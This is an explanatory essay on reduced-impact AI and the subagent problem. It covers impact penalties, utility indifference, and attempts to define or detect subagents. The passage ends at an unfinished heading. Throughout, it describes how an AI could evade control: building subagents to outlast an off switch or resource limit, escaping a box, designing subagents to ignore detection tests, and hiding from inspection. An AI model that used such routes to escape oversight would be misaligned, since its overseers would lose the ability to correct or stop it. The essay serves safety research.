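# Reduced-Impact AI and Subagents: Limiting Influence Instead of Forbidding Creation

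## Reduced impact and the problem of subagents

Reduced-impact AI, also called low-impact AI, is an approach to AI safety in which designers give an AI a goal and a penalty for large changes to the world. They hope that even a very capable AI will then do its job and leave almost everything else as it was. A subagent is anything an AI creates or recruits that then pursues goals by making its own decisions, such as a copy of the AI's program running on another computer or a robot it has built and sent off. Subagents matter to this approach because a restriction on an AI usually applies only to that AI, and one of the easier ways around it is to make a second agent that the restriction does not cover. Much of the thinking on both subjects comes from Stuart Armstrong, who was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

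### A goal and a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from three ordinary tasks: making paperclips, filtering the spam from an email account, and curing a particular person's cancer. An AI of modest ability will do these roughly as its owners intend, because the best it can manage is to improve the factory or sort the messages. A very powerful AI could get rid of the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying her body. To make as many paperclips as possible, it would do best to take over the Earth's resources and then start on the other planets. These plans involve no mistake in reasoning, because each goal covers only one thing and gives the AI no reason to spare anything else.

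Armstrong and Levinstein object to fixing an AI's goal by adding exceptions, as in "make paperclips, and don't kill anyone", because the list has to grow with the AI's power. A more powerful AI can do harm in more ways, so the designers must add clauses about imprisonment, lost happiness, lost liberty and so on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the same point with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. The designers can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall. It will sacrifice anything the designers forgot to protect if doing so helps even slightly with moving the box.

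A penalty on large changes of every kind requires less foresight from designers. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons why one general penalty might work for many tasks. They argue that side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), and that unplanned changes tend to be bad because the current state of the world already reflects human preferences to some extent.

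Armstrong and Levinstein write the combined objective as a subtraction:

U = u − μD

Here u scores how well the AI does its task, D is the impact penalty, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task score. The AI tries to maximize U. D measures change from a baseline, which in their paper is the world in which the AI was never turned on.

The proposal requires u to be bounded, with a score near the maximum fairly easy to reach. D has no upper limit. As an invented example, let u be the share of spam that the AI catches, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and set μ to 1. Ordinary filtering might catch 98% of the spam and disturb very little, giving u = 0.98, D = 0.01 and U = 0.97. Shutting down the internet gives u = 1 but a huge penalty, perhaps D = 500, so U = −499. If doing nothing incurs no penalty, no plan with D above 1/μ can beat doing nothing, because u can never exceed 1.

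Let u be the number of paperclips, with no ceiling. A plan with D = 500 is worth carrying out if it yields more than 500 extra paperclips, and turning a continent into factories yields far more. Putting a ceiling on D would also fail, because once the AI had done enough damage to reach it, further damage would not increase D.

The bound on u does not make the AI safe by itself, so the restraint has to come from D. An AI whose score stops at ten paperclips can still raise the probability that it really has ten. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, mentions one that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has.

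It is hard to find a value of μ that is both safe and useful. The natural procedure is to start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the designers might lower μ a million times with no effect and then, on the next step, skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. A useful range may not even exist. If people notice that the AI has acted at all, they will talk about it, and that talk might affect economic policy or the future of AI development, which is already a large impact.

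Experiments have been more encouraging, though they are very small. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested a penalty of this type in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Their agent never reached its goal when the penalty's weight was above 1, and it caused side effects when the weight was very small. At weights in between, it completed the task without side effects, so lowering the weight step by step seemed to work. But episodes lasted at most 20 moves and the agent had only five actions, so it was far simpler than an AI that might find the cliff Armstrong and Levinstein describe. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that is adjusted while the system runs, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

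### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Turner and colleagues work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback, and much of the later work on impact uses its vocabulary. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action the agent might take in each state of its world, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. The *no-op*, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing.

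The *attainable utility* of a reward function is how much of that reward the agent could obtain from its current state if it tried to maximise it. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, uses the example of a robot on a grid that earns a reward of 1 the first time it steps on a certain button. Each turn of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so a robot n moves from the button can attain γⁿ. If γ is 0.9, the attainable utility is 0.9 from the next square and about 0.43 from eight squares away. Walking towards the button therefore raises the robot's attainable utility even if it never presses the button, and one family of impact penalties applies to such changes.

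Gridworlds suit impact measures because the whole state is visible. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because those agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely.

### Four ways round a restriction

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong (2015) finds the same gap in several proposals for controlling an AI. Here, A is the original agent and SA is its subagent.

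The off switch is the clearest example. Installing one is easy, and Armstrong thinks designers can also motivate A to let people press it. One method, called utility indifference, gives A a compensating reward on shutdown, set so that A neither gains nor loses when someone presses the switch. But if A has already built SA to carry on the task, pressing the switch stops A and the task continues. The compensation does not prevent this. *Human Control* (2023), which reviews the method, points out that an indifferent agent will not necessarily avoid creating subagents that resist correction. The people at the switch then have to find and stop SA, which may be in several places and may have no switch.

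A limit on resources fails in much the same way. Designers might tell A to achieve some result X using only a fixed number of computer cycles. A can use those cycles to write SA, an agent that pursues X with no limit on its cycles. This works whenever building SA takes fewer cycles than the limit allows. Caps on energy have the same weakness. *Tackling the subagent problem* (Armstrong, 2016) adds that an instruction to stay inside a given space does too.

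The satisficer takes a little more explaining. A maximiser looks for the best available outcome, whereas a satisficer is content once its expected score reaches some level. Armstrong's 2011 example has a target of 9 paperclips, so it stops when it is 90% sure of having made ten. That sounds much safer than an AI that wants every paperclip it can get. Yet a maximiser with the same goal never makes a worse decision than the satisficer would, and so

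E(u, given that a maximiser of u exists) ≥ E(u, given that a satisficer of u exists),

where E stands for the expected value. (Armstrong sets aside the case in which other agents punish you for being a maximiser.) If the satisficer has some complicated plan that would reach its target, it could instead turn itself into a maximiser and leave the plan to that. Where rewriting itself is simple and the plan is not, the rewrite is the easier way to be content.

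A commenter on the post, BruceyB, found a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses them. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, which makes her expectation 8.5 and leaves her short of her target. As a maximiser she would refuse, and her expectation would be exactly 9, so she becomes one.

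Another commenter objected that Armstrong had built his conclusion into the model. If the agent's score itself stops rising at 9, the agent gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong answered that such an agent already is a maximiser, one with a bounded score, and the two more or less agreed that they differed only over terminology. Outside cases like Sally's, the argument probably establishes less than its title suggests. A satisficer is indifferent among all the plans that reach its target, so it need not become a maximiser, but nothing in its goal counts against doing so. That is still a problem for anyone relying on satisficing for safety. Locking the satisficer's own code doesn't help either, since, as a further comment noted, it could then build a separate maximiser as a subagent.

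Armstrong's remaining example is a boxed Oracle, an AI that only answers questions and that its designers have cut off from the outside world. An Oracle that must stay in its box can obey that rule and still arrange for an unboxed copy of itself, for instance by giving an answer that contains a program somebody outside will run.

### Why almost any goal favours subagents

In all of these cases, the designers applied the restriction to A's power supply, processor, decision rule or location. Armstrong argues more generally that A has a reason to create subagents whatever its goal, even with no restriction to escape. An agent that shares A's goal will tend to do things that A considers useful. It can work while A is busy elsewhere, and it can continue if something happens to A. In a 2016 post, Armstrong calls a powerful subagent "the ultimate convergent instrumental goal", meaning that it is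 useful for so many purposes that agents with quite different goals would all want one. A restriction on A strengthens the case, since SA may be able to do, without penalty, work that A would be penalized for or could not do at all.

The claim has limits, since building a subagent takes effort that may not be worthwhile for a small enough task. A reader of the 2015 post also pointed out that humans are powerful minds, yet have not managed to make agents that reliably pursue their makers' goals. The reply in the discussion was that people would do much better if they could copy their brains and edit the copies. That seems right for AIs in particular, because copying is the easy part for software. Designers could try to keep an AI away from its own source code, but a world that has built one AI will have many tools for building others.

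Once SA exists, A has no reason to get rid of it. While SA is still helping, stopping it would lower A's expected score. When the task is finished, stopping SA takes some effort and gains A nothing, so a satisficer that has reached its target may leave its subagents running. Giving A the goal of shutting down does not change this, because that goal covers only A, even though the designers meant everything to stop. If A's goal is to do X and then switch itself off, A fulfils it completely when X is done and A is off, however many subagents are still at work.

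Coding agents already delegate routinely. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examines three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) that decide for themselves whether, when and how to start subagents. On the hard tasks of the longest benchmark, Claude Code created an average of about 134 subagents per task.

Designers who want to close the gap can try to forbid A from creating subagents, or they can permit subagents and limit A's influence on the world, whether direct or through a subagent. A ban requires a definition of a subagent, which Armstrong considers almost impossible to write. To limit influence instead, designers must define it by a measure D that is just as large when SA remakes the planet as when A does so directly, and that stays large even when a clever A looks for a way to make it small.

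## What counts as a subagent, and why a ban is hard to write

A ban on subagents has to specify in advance which of the things A might make are forbidden. Some cases are easy. A copy of A's program running on a rented server is a subagent, and a hammer isn't. But a capable AI will consider plans its designers never thought of, and it may build whatever the ban doesn't cover.

### Hard cases

*The subagent problem is really hard* lists a few things that might or might not be subagents, beginning with a corporation. Suppose A founds a company and hires directors and staff. The company has aims, makes plans and keeps operating without A, though perhaps nobody there has heard of A's goal. Another example is a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate. If no single piece does any significant planning, each will look harmless to an inspector who examines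 them one at a time.

People are hard to classify for a different reason, since A recruits them rather than creating them. Employees carry out A's instructions using their own judgement, and so do people A has seduced. A ban covering everyone who acts on A's words would stop A from asking an electrician to change a fuse, but exempting people altogether would let A hire or charm a whole workforce. A rule in between would need a measure of how much persuasion is too much.

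One of Armstrong's examples is a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer. Water flowing through different channels can carry out a calculation, much as current does in a chip, and a person looking at the pile may have no way to tell. Another example is an idea that spreads from person to person and changes what they do, "making us all into its subagents". Such an idea has no location, and A would need to say it only once.

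*Detecting agents and subagents* (2015), an earlier post in the same series, argues that agents need not have recognisable sensors, limbs and goals. Someone could easily hide an agent in the movements of the solar system or the traffic of the internet, and the people searching for it would struggle even to define what they were looking for.

Ordinary laws are often vague too, and courts settle the doubtful cases afterwards. That works less well on an AI that looks for those cases in advance. Armstrong (2016) writes in *Tackling the subagent problem* that an imperfect definition is "simply an excuse" to create a subagent that skirts its limits.

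### Intelligences that react and plan

The best definition of subagents Armstrong had found by 2015 was "reactive intelligences with planning abilities". A meteor heading towards Earth would normally have an enormous influence on the future, but a capable agent with plans for Earth would divert it, leaving it with hardly any influence. Designers could therefore test for such agents by asking whether large random events would lose their effect. This test helps with hard cases because it ignores what the agent is made of. A company, a swarm of programs or a pile of wet rocks would all count if they diverted the meteor.

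A can get around the test by programming SA not to react in whatever way the definition describes. If the definition is about meteors, SA ignores meteors. This makes SA only a little worse at its job, because meteors are rare. The designers could add floods, power cuts and market crashes to the test, but A would then work out which of them SA could ignore without doing its job much worse.

Armstrong also describes a problem that doesn't depend on SA's design. Suppose an alien agent on an asteroid will optimise the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. A test that looks for signs of optimisation would then find them when Earth has no subagent, and might find none when Earth has a quiet one, so the alien could completely reverse the definition. The example is far-fetched, but designers can't just design the test to ignore other agents, because that would require the definition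 of an agent that they are trying to write.

### The robot and the hundred doors

In a 2016 post, Armstrong tries to define subagents by the information they process. In his example, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip and knows that one of a hundred doors has one behind it. Opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy is about to go to sleep, but it can program a simple robot to open a door and fetch the paperclip. The robot has a sound recorder, and an announcement will reveal the right door a few seconds after Clippy falls asleep.

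The robot finds the paperclip 1% of the time if it picks a door at random, and 100% of the time if it processes the announcement. This gap is evidence that the robot has decided something that Clippy could not have decided in advance. Picking one door out of a hundred equally likely ones takes about 6.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100), so "making its own decisions" begins to look like something designers could measure.

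Armstrong then adds a human guard who tries to keep the robot away from the doors. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking. With a giant cannon, it has to find out where the guard is. With neither, it has to bargain with, seduce or trick the guard in conversation. Each method requires more information processing than the one before. By varying the guards and obstacles, designers might build a scale that runs from a fixed action, such as choosing a random door, up to Clippy moving into the robot and controlling it fully. A ban could then forbid anything above a certain point on the scale.

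Armstrong ends by saying that the idea will probably fail "without something more", but doesn't say why. The guard example suggests one reason. The robot with the bomb processes the least information and does the most harm, so a ban on high scores would push Clippy towards the bomb. Such a ban could also cover ordinary machines that nobody wants to ban. A post office's sorting machine, for example, may choose among thousands of routes for each letter, which is a harder choice than one door in a hundred.

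The problem of scattered code arises here too. Suppose Clippy has a hundred robots and gives each of them one door, with orders to open it only on hearing its number. Exactly one robot will move, and Clippy will get its paperclip every time. Yet each robot only chooses whether to open its door, and it almost never does, so its behaviour carries less than a tenth of a bit. Designers who measure the robots individually will find almost nothing. They would have to know that the hundred robots belong together, which was also the difficulty with the thousand pieces of code.

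### "If you die, you fail"

A ban might avoid describing subagents by requiring that A would have little influence if A stopped. Armstrong considers such a rule, which he sums up as "If you die, you fail, no other can continue your quest". A copy of A on another server breaks this rule because it would carry on after A's destruction. A loyal company or an idea that people keep spreading breaks it for the same reason.

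A can get around this rule by building subagents that would carefully reverse their earlier influence if anything destroyed A. Suppose the subagent SA is covering a continent with factories. To apply the rule, the designers (or A itself, when it evaluates its plans) imagine that A stops working. In that imagined future, SA takes down the factories and restores the land, so little of A's influence remains. But A actually keeps running, so the factories stay. The rule may even make matters worse, because a subagent that can both transform a continent and restore it has to be more powerful than one that can only transform it.

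Armstrong mentions some informal proposals based on a sense of identity but doesn't think much of them. The hope is that if A regards its subagents as part of itself, restrictions on A will extend to them. Gunnar_Zarncke, a commenter on the post, saw no reason why A's notion of itself could not include them, and thought the only question was where to draw the line. Armstrong points out that humans have a firm sense of identity partly because each of us lives in one body and can't easily copy it, and that a sense of identity might not survive in an AI without those limits. Even if it did, it might not prevent subagents, since, as Gunnar_Zarncke also said, people know who they are and still send others on errands.

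### What a boulder could have done

Armstrong returned to the question in 2020 with *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which uses a grid with a red button and an impact penalty that depends on how easily the agent, A, could reach that button. A stays at home and sends a subagent, SA, past the button. The designers would like to penalize A for this because SA was one square from the button and "could" have gone south to press it. But A doesn't need to build something that has options. SA might be brainless and only able to go straight, or it might be a boulder that A has set rolling, and it's hard to give any meaning to "suppose the boulder decided to go south instead".

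The same supposition causes no difficulty for A. The designers have a list of the actions open to A on each turn, and their model represents its policy separately, so they can replace that policy with one that heads for the button and calculate what would happen. A boulder has no list of actions and no policy to replace. Its momentum determines its path, and imagining it with a different momentum means imagining that A pushed it differently.

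But a robot with a fixed program is in much the same position. Its program and the laws of physics determine its path, and if we imagine a different program, we are imagining that A built something else. So "could have" seems to apply to the robot mainly because we have chosen to describe it with a list of moves, like a piece in a board game. To use those words in a ban, designers would have to say what counts as an available action for objects that A has not yet invented.

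### A causal definition of an agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a better test in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would choose its actions differently if they had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so only the firm is an agent. Armstrong's boulder would presumably fail the test too, because it would keep rolling along the same line wherever the designers put the button.

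Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change will start going left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose.

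The test turns this into a series of experiments. An experimenter changes one rule of the situation, such as the iciness, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's way of deciding changes. The experimenter also cuts the mouse's choice off from all its effects. If the mouse was adapting for the sake of those effects, it should now stop. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies the decisions in a system, the goals those decisions serve, and which of them belong to the same agent.

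Kenton and colleagues give the most precise definition of an agent available, but it would not support a ban as it stands. They define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. For example, if somebody altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat attached to it would not adapt, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not because it no longer changes.

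If a ban covers only things that are agents by themselves, A can build SA with a fixed program without breaking it. If the ban also counts the creation process, then SA together with A is an agent, but A was one already. The boulder together with A would also count as an agent, because A would have pushed it in another direction had the button been somewhere else. Either way, the ban treats the boulder and the robot with the fixed program the same. It would still cover a subagent that goes on learning, which is probably the more dangerous kind, though A would then have a reason to do the learning first and freeze the result.

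The five assumptions also rule out separate agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues show that when a human and a robot want the same outcome, their procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. This is a problem because the subagent that A has most reason to build is one with A's own goal. The procedure would find SA's decisions but attribute them to A, so it would count one agent both before and after SA's creation.

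The experiments also rely on the agents' cooperation. The proof assumes that every agent knows about each change in the rules and makes its best response to it. A subagent built to pass inspection could ignore the changes it recognised as tests, just as it could ignore the meteor.

What counts as a subagent also depends on which variables the investigator puts in the model. Kenton and colleagues describe a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, gives it estimates of how good they are. A detailed model of this system contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, though both are accurate.

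Kenton and colleagues wanted to help researchers draw correct models of AI systems, and none of this counts much against their definition for that purpose. In a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a reader wrote that the definition "serves to crystallise how hard it is to identify agents" more than it shows how to do it, and asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors answered that a reflex would be different had humans evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. The same author agreed that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, but thought the work was valuable for clarifying thinking. The author considered humans "proper agents" because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but had only half-developed ideas about how to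 separate proper agents from the rest.

### Detecting agency since 2025

Later researchers have disagreed about whether agency is a fact that a test could detect. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make an arbitrary choice before judging whether something meets any of these four conditions. A person holding a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. On what counts as the source of an action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who admit that their own test depends on the variables in the model.

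Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion about goals. They examine a measure that rates a system as more goal-directed the better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it optimises some goal. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. They also ask how anyone could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a certain margin. This matters for a ban on subagents that share A's goal, since A could give SA a goal that differed in some detail. Any case involving A and SA also has at least two agents, which makes the measure harder to compute. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

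Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the idea that agency depends on the observer, because it could then no longer be an objective feature of a system. That is a fair description of what the idea costs, though it doesn't refute the argument for it. Their own proposal is a modern relative of the hundred doors. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information:

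- Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory but follow fixed rules.
- Class III systems change their own rules in response to what they have done.

Only Class III systems can be agents, they argue, and they don't claim that all of them are.

A ban on Class III systems would cover some harmless systems and miss some that it should catch. One example given of Class III is an electrical component that adjusts its own sensitivity according to its recent activity, which is no threat to anybody. A robot that walks to whichever door an announcement names would seem to belong in Class I, along with the simple thermostat, because anyone who sees which door it opens can work out what it heard.

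Other recent definitions are meant to describe commercial AI products, and A could get round them easily. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue objectives through multi-step plans, and track the state of its surroundings. This excludes systems that treat each input separately and remember nothing, but A could build SA out of many such systems and have them leave notes for one another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that scores AI systems on qualities such as purpose, foresight and persistence, with levels that serve as thresholds for managing risk. Part of the test is whether a system keeps to its goal when somebody tries to redirect it, so a subagent could be designed to give way during the test to lower its score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation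 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a system with the wrong objectives may look compliant because compliance is useful to it, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems become more capable.

### Banning only superintelligences

A ban may not have to cover electricians and sorting machines. A commenter on the 2015 post argued that subagents less capable than a superintelligence are much less dangerous without their controller. Armstrong asked why a restricted AI would settle for anything weaker than a superintelligence. The commenter replied that banning the creation of other superintelligences still seemed easier than banning every subagent. Armstrong asked how such a ban would work. He saw no way to impose it through A's goals and thought a physical restriction was more plausible.

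The commenter has a point, because the narrower ban would avoid many of the hard cases, such as whether an employee is a subagent. But the designers would have to define a superintelligence, and A could comply with the ban by creating many slightly weaker subagents, or one that improves itself later. A corporation of the weaker subagents might be as capable as the superintelligence the ban forbids.

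Physically restricting what an AI can do avoids the need to define "subagent". Armstrong noted in 2016 that limiting an AI to a specific set of outputs could leave it unable to create subagents. An AI that can only move a chess piece is probably safe in this respect. But the set has to be very small, because an AI that can write a paragraph can ask someone to create a subagent for it, and most of what people want from a powerful AI requires at least a paragraph of output.

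Another commenter, AlexMennen, suspected that stopping a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls that give it no incentive to evade them by using subagents. Armstrong suspected the same, but thought the question still deserved some attention.

### What a ban would need

The basic criterion is still missing. *Defining agents*, a page from the research group Dovetail, lists as an open research problem a formal test of whether a system contains an agent and where in the system that agent is. A ban needs more than this. A has to apply it to plans, before there is anything to examine, and it has to cover people and companies as well as machines. (Some formal models avoid the problem by assuming that designers already know which actions create an agent.)

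Designers could settle part of this by choosing a boundary, a set of variables and a threshold, and accepting that A will sometimes refuse to do harmless things. Abel and colleagues' argument doesn't rule that out, since a frame can be arbitrary and still be clear. It is harder to write a definition that still works when a very capable AI is designing things to get around it. None of these definitions meets that requirement, and one mistake may be enough to defeat a ban, because the ban doesn't restrict a subagent that falls just outside the definition, however much that subagent goes on to do.

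## The argument for limiting influence instead

*The subagent problem is really hard* proposes a way to do without a definition of subagents. In a short passage headed "No subagent versus no influential subagents", Armstrong points out that most reduced-impact methods neither stop A from creating subagents nor make it destroy them, but do keep those subagents from having much influence. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

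1. Nobody can define subagents well enough to restrict them directly.
2. A subagent is dangerous because of its effects on the world.
3. A penalty on A's total influence counts effects that pass through things A has made.
4. So the penalty restrains subagents, and nobody has to recognise them.

The difficulty of defining subagents may be temporary. The essay *We are confused about agency* argues that economics, statistics, decision theory and neighbouring fields probably already contain most of the concepts needed to explain agency, though several readers disagreed. But the essay also compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and a great variety of forms and mechanisms. If that comparison is right, even a good theory of agency might not yield a definition precise enough for a ban. The argument for limiting influence doesn't depend on the difficulty being permanent,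 because a perfect definition would give designers another option without making a penalty on influence less effective.

The second premise is easy to accept for a subagent that is already taking over factories, but harder to accept for one that does nothing now and could act in ten years. If D covers only the near future, A can build a subagent that waits to act without penalty, so D has to include everything A expects to follow from its actions. With that condition the premise seems right, since a subagent that never changes anything is no threat to the rest of the world.

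### How a penalty reaches subagents

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with a baseline in which nobody ever turned A on. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers who study side effects often use a similar baseline, in which the agent takes no action. With this kind of baseline, the designers don't have to say who caused each difference. If SA exists only because A was turned on, everything SA does happens in only one of the two worlds and adds to D.

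In the spam filter example with μ = 1, shutting down the internet left A with U = −499. If A builds SA and SA shuts down the internet, the two worlds differ just as much, so A's score is no better. The same is true if A founds a company to do it or spreads an idea that persuades people to do it. If A instead writes a small helper program that sorts messages on a spare computer, raising u from 0.98 to 0.99 and leaving D at 0.01, U rises from 0.97 to 0.98. A will build the helper, and A's owners have no reason to object. A ban on creating subagents would have to classify all of these cases correctly.

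The comparison also works when A creates many subagents. If A builds a thousand that each make only a small difference, D includes their combined effect because they all exist because of A. The comparison wouldn't help with a thousand AIs that people had built separately. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none does alone. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but they call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no similar problems remain.

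### Where the argument could fail

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the penalty counts what A does through others. Some natural definitions of D make this premise false. For example, if D measures how much A itself could achieve, a subagent that A doesn't control can become very powerful while D stays small, because A itself can achieve no more than before.

The choice of baseline can cause the same failure. Suppose the designers compare the actual world on each turn with the one that would have resulted had A done nothing on that turn. Once SA is running, A can stop acting permanently, and the two worlds will be identical no matter what SA does. In a 2020 post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that a subagent undermines every impact measure that uses this baseline. If the designers instead compare the actual world with one in which A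 never acted, and measure what happens in the world rather than what A can do, he finds that it doesn't matter whether SA is independent or just an extension of A.

Researchers are still developing penalties based on what an agent could achieve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue various rewards it isn't asked to pursue. The reasoning is that an action with large effects on many of these rewards probably also has a large effect on what the designers really want. The penalty is a sensible way to catch side effects of A's own actions, but this reasoning doesn't show that it would catch side effects of SA's actions.

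Another weakness is that A calculates D itself, using its own estimates of probability. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what would happen if A modified the part of itself that makes those estimates. For instance, if the designers had carelessly defined an estimate as the output of a particular box, A could physically alter the box. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions had at least as low an impact.

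Commenters on the 2020 post disagreed about whether designers can avoid having to recognise subagents. One suggested choosing the measured quantities so that creating a subagent would always be penalised. Another objected that this would require a general account of what a subagent is, which they thought was impossible. The first replied that designers only need to identify the state of the world before A has built anything, and can treat every other state alike.

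That reply seems correct, but the objector's second point is harder to answer. Showing that a subagent incurs some penalty isn't enough, because A will compare that penalty with those of its other options. SA may control the measured quantities much more finely than A could with its other actions, so creating SA might incur a smaller penalty than almost anything else useful A could do. The participants agreed that designers have to make this comparison.

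### Existence, creation, influence and independence

In 2016 Armstrong listed four things about subagents that designers might try to rule out: their existence, creation, influence and independence. He matched each with a method he had worked on. Restricting A to a specific set of outputs can stop it from creating subagents. Detecting importance can ensure that any subagents have little influence. "Pre-corriged" methods keep subagents aligned with A, so that if A had a well-defined goal of dying, it could end them all too.

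"Pre-corriged" is a play on *corrigible*, which describes an AI that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Suppose A makes paperclips today and its operators will switch it to staples tomorrow. An ordinary corrigible A will accept the switch, but today it has no reason to build subagents that will accept it too. *Resource gathering and precorriged agents* proposes making A care now about goals it may have later, as well as its current one. A would then have a reason to keep control of its subagents. More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also addressed the independence of subagents, with a method meant to pass an agent's willingness to accept correction on to every agent descended from it.

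Armstrong thought influence and independence could be particularly tricky. A formal definition of importance might not match the informal one, and nobody had defined the goal of dying well enough to give it to an AI.

Armstrong put reduced impact under existence in 2016, writing that such methods "can prevent subagents from being created" by requiring A's interventions to be non-disruptive or undetectable. Four months earlier, in 2015, he had written that most of these methods don't preclude the creation of subagents. These statements can both be true, because a reduced-impact AI has no rule against subagents, but the penalty for creating one may be too high. Building SA uses parts and electricity and leaves traces, and a strict enough D will penalise A for these. An AI that has to be undetectable in the future would want to erase every trace of its existence, and Armstrong notes that its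 subagents would presumably be traces. With a looser penalty, A can build a subagent that does very little, so designers can't infer from a small D that there are no subagents.

### Detecting agents by their importance

In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong proposes detecting importance by using the ideas behind reduced impact in reverse. Designers would look for whatever makes the most difference to the future, instead of asking whether an AI makes little difference. A slice of space-time around the moment when someone turns on a superintelligent AI contains the weather, the stock markets, every living person and the AI. Anyone who wanted to predict the next century from this slice would want to know about the AI before anything else. Armstrong therefore defines the agent as the part of the slice that would be most valuable to know about, or to change if that were possible.

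What counts as valuable depends on the observer, and an observer with particular interests would give a biased answer, as a keen gardener might by picking out the rainfall. Armstrong uses an imaginary AI from *Resource gathering and precorriged agents* that wants only to gather resources. The simplest version will learn at some future date, perhaps from an observation of a distant galaxy, whether to maximise or minimise paperclips. Each is equally likely, so for now an extra paperclip has an expected value of zero (½ × 1 − ½ × 1). But resources will be useful either way, so the AI collects them. This version is still biased. If a committee decided how many paperclips the world should have, the AI would desperately want to be its president, but it would care much less about a committee for staples. Armstrong removes most of the bias by giving the AI a wide range of possible goals, each as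 likely as its exact opposite.

The thought experiment then uses two copies of this observer. A passive copy receives all the details of the slice and can send only a short message to an active copy, which will gather resources. Almost any other powerful agent would compete for those resources, so the message would almost certainly mention the superintelligent AI. In another version, the observer can change a few facts about the slice, and the designers look at which ones it chooses.

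To find subagents, designers would repeat this for successive slices. Importance gathers around the events leading up to A's creation and is most concentrated when A is turned on, or when it escapes if its makers had confined it. If A's importance later falls suddenly, A may have broken down or built SA. The second explanation is more likely if the importance has jumped to another place. The method can also show whether A still controls SA. If A does, the observer would still gain a lot by changing A's goal, because SA would follow.

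Armstrong adds a test that relies on the link between the two agents. Finding a powerful SA is strong evidence that a powerful A existed earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that learning about either one is worth 10 to the observer. Learning about both might be worth only 12, because each fact provides much of the same information as the other. Learning about two unrelated agents would be worth closer to 20.

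### Two ways to hide

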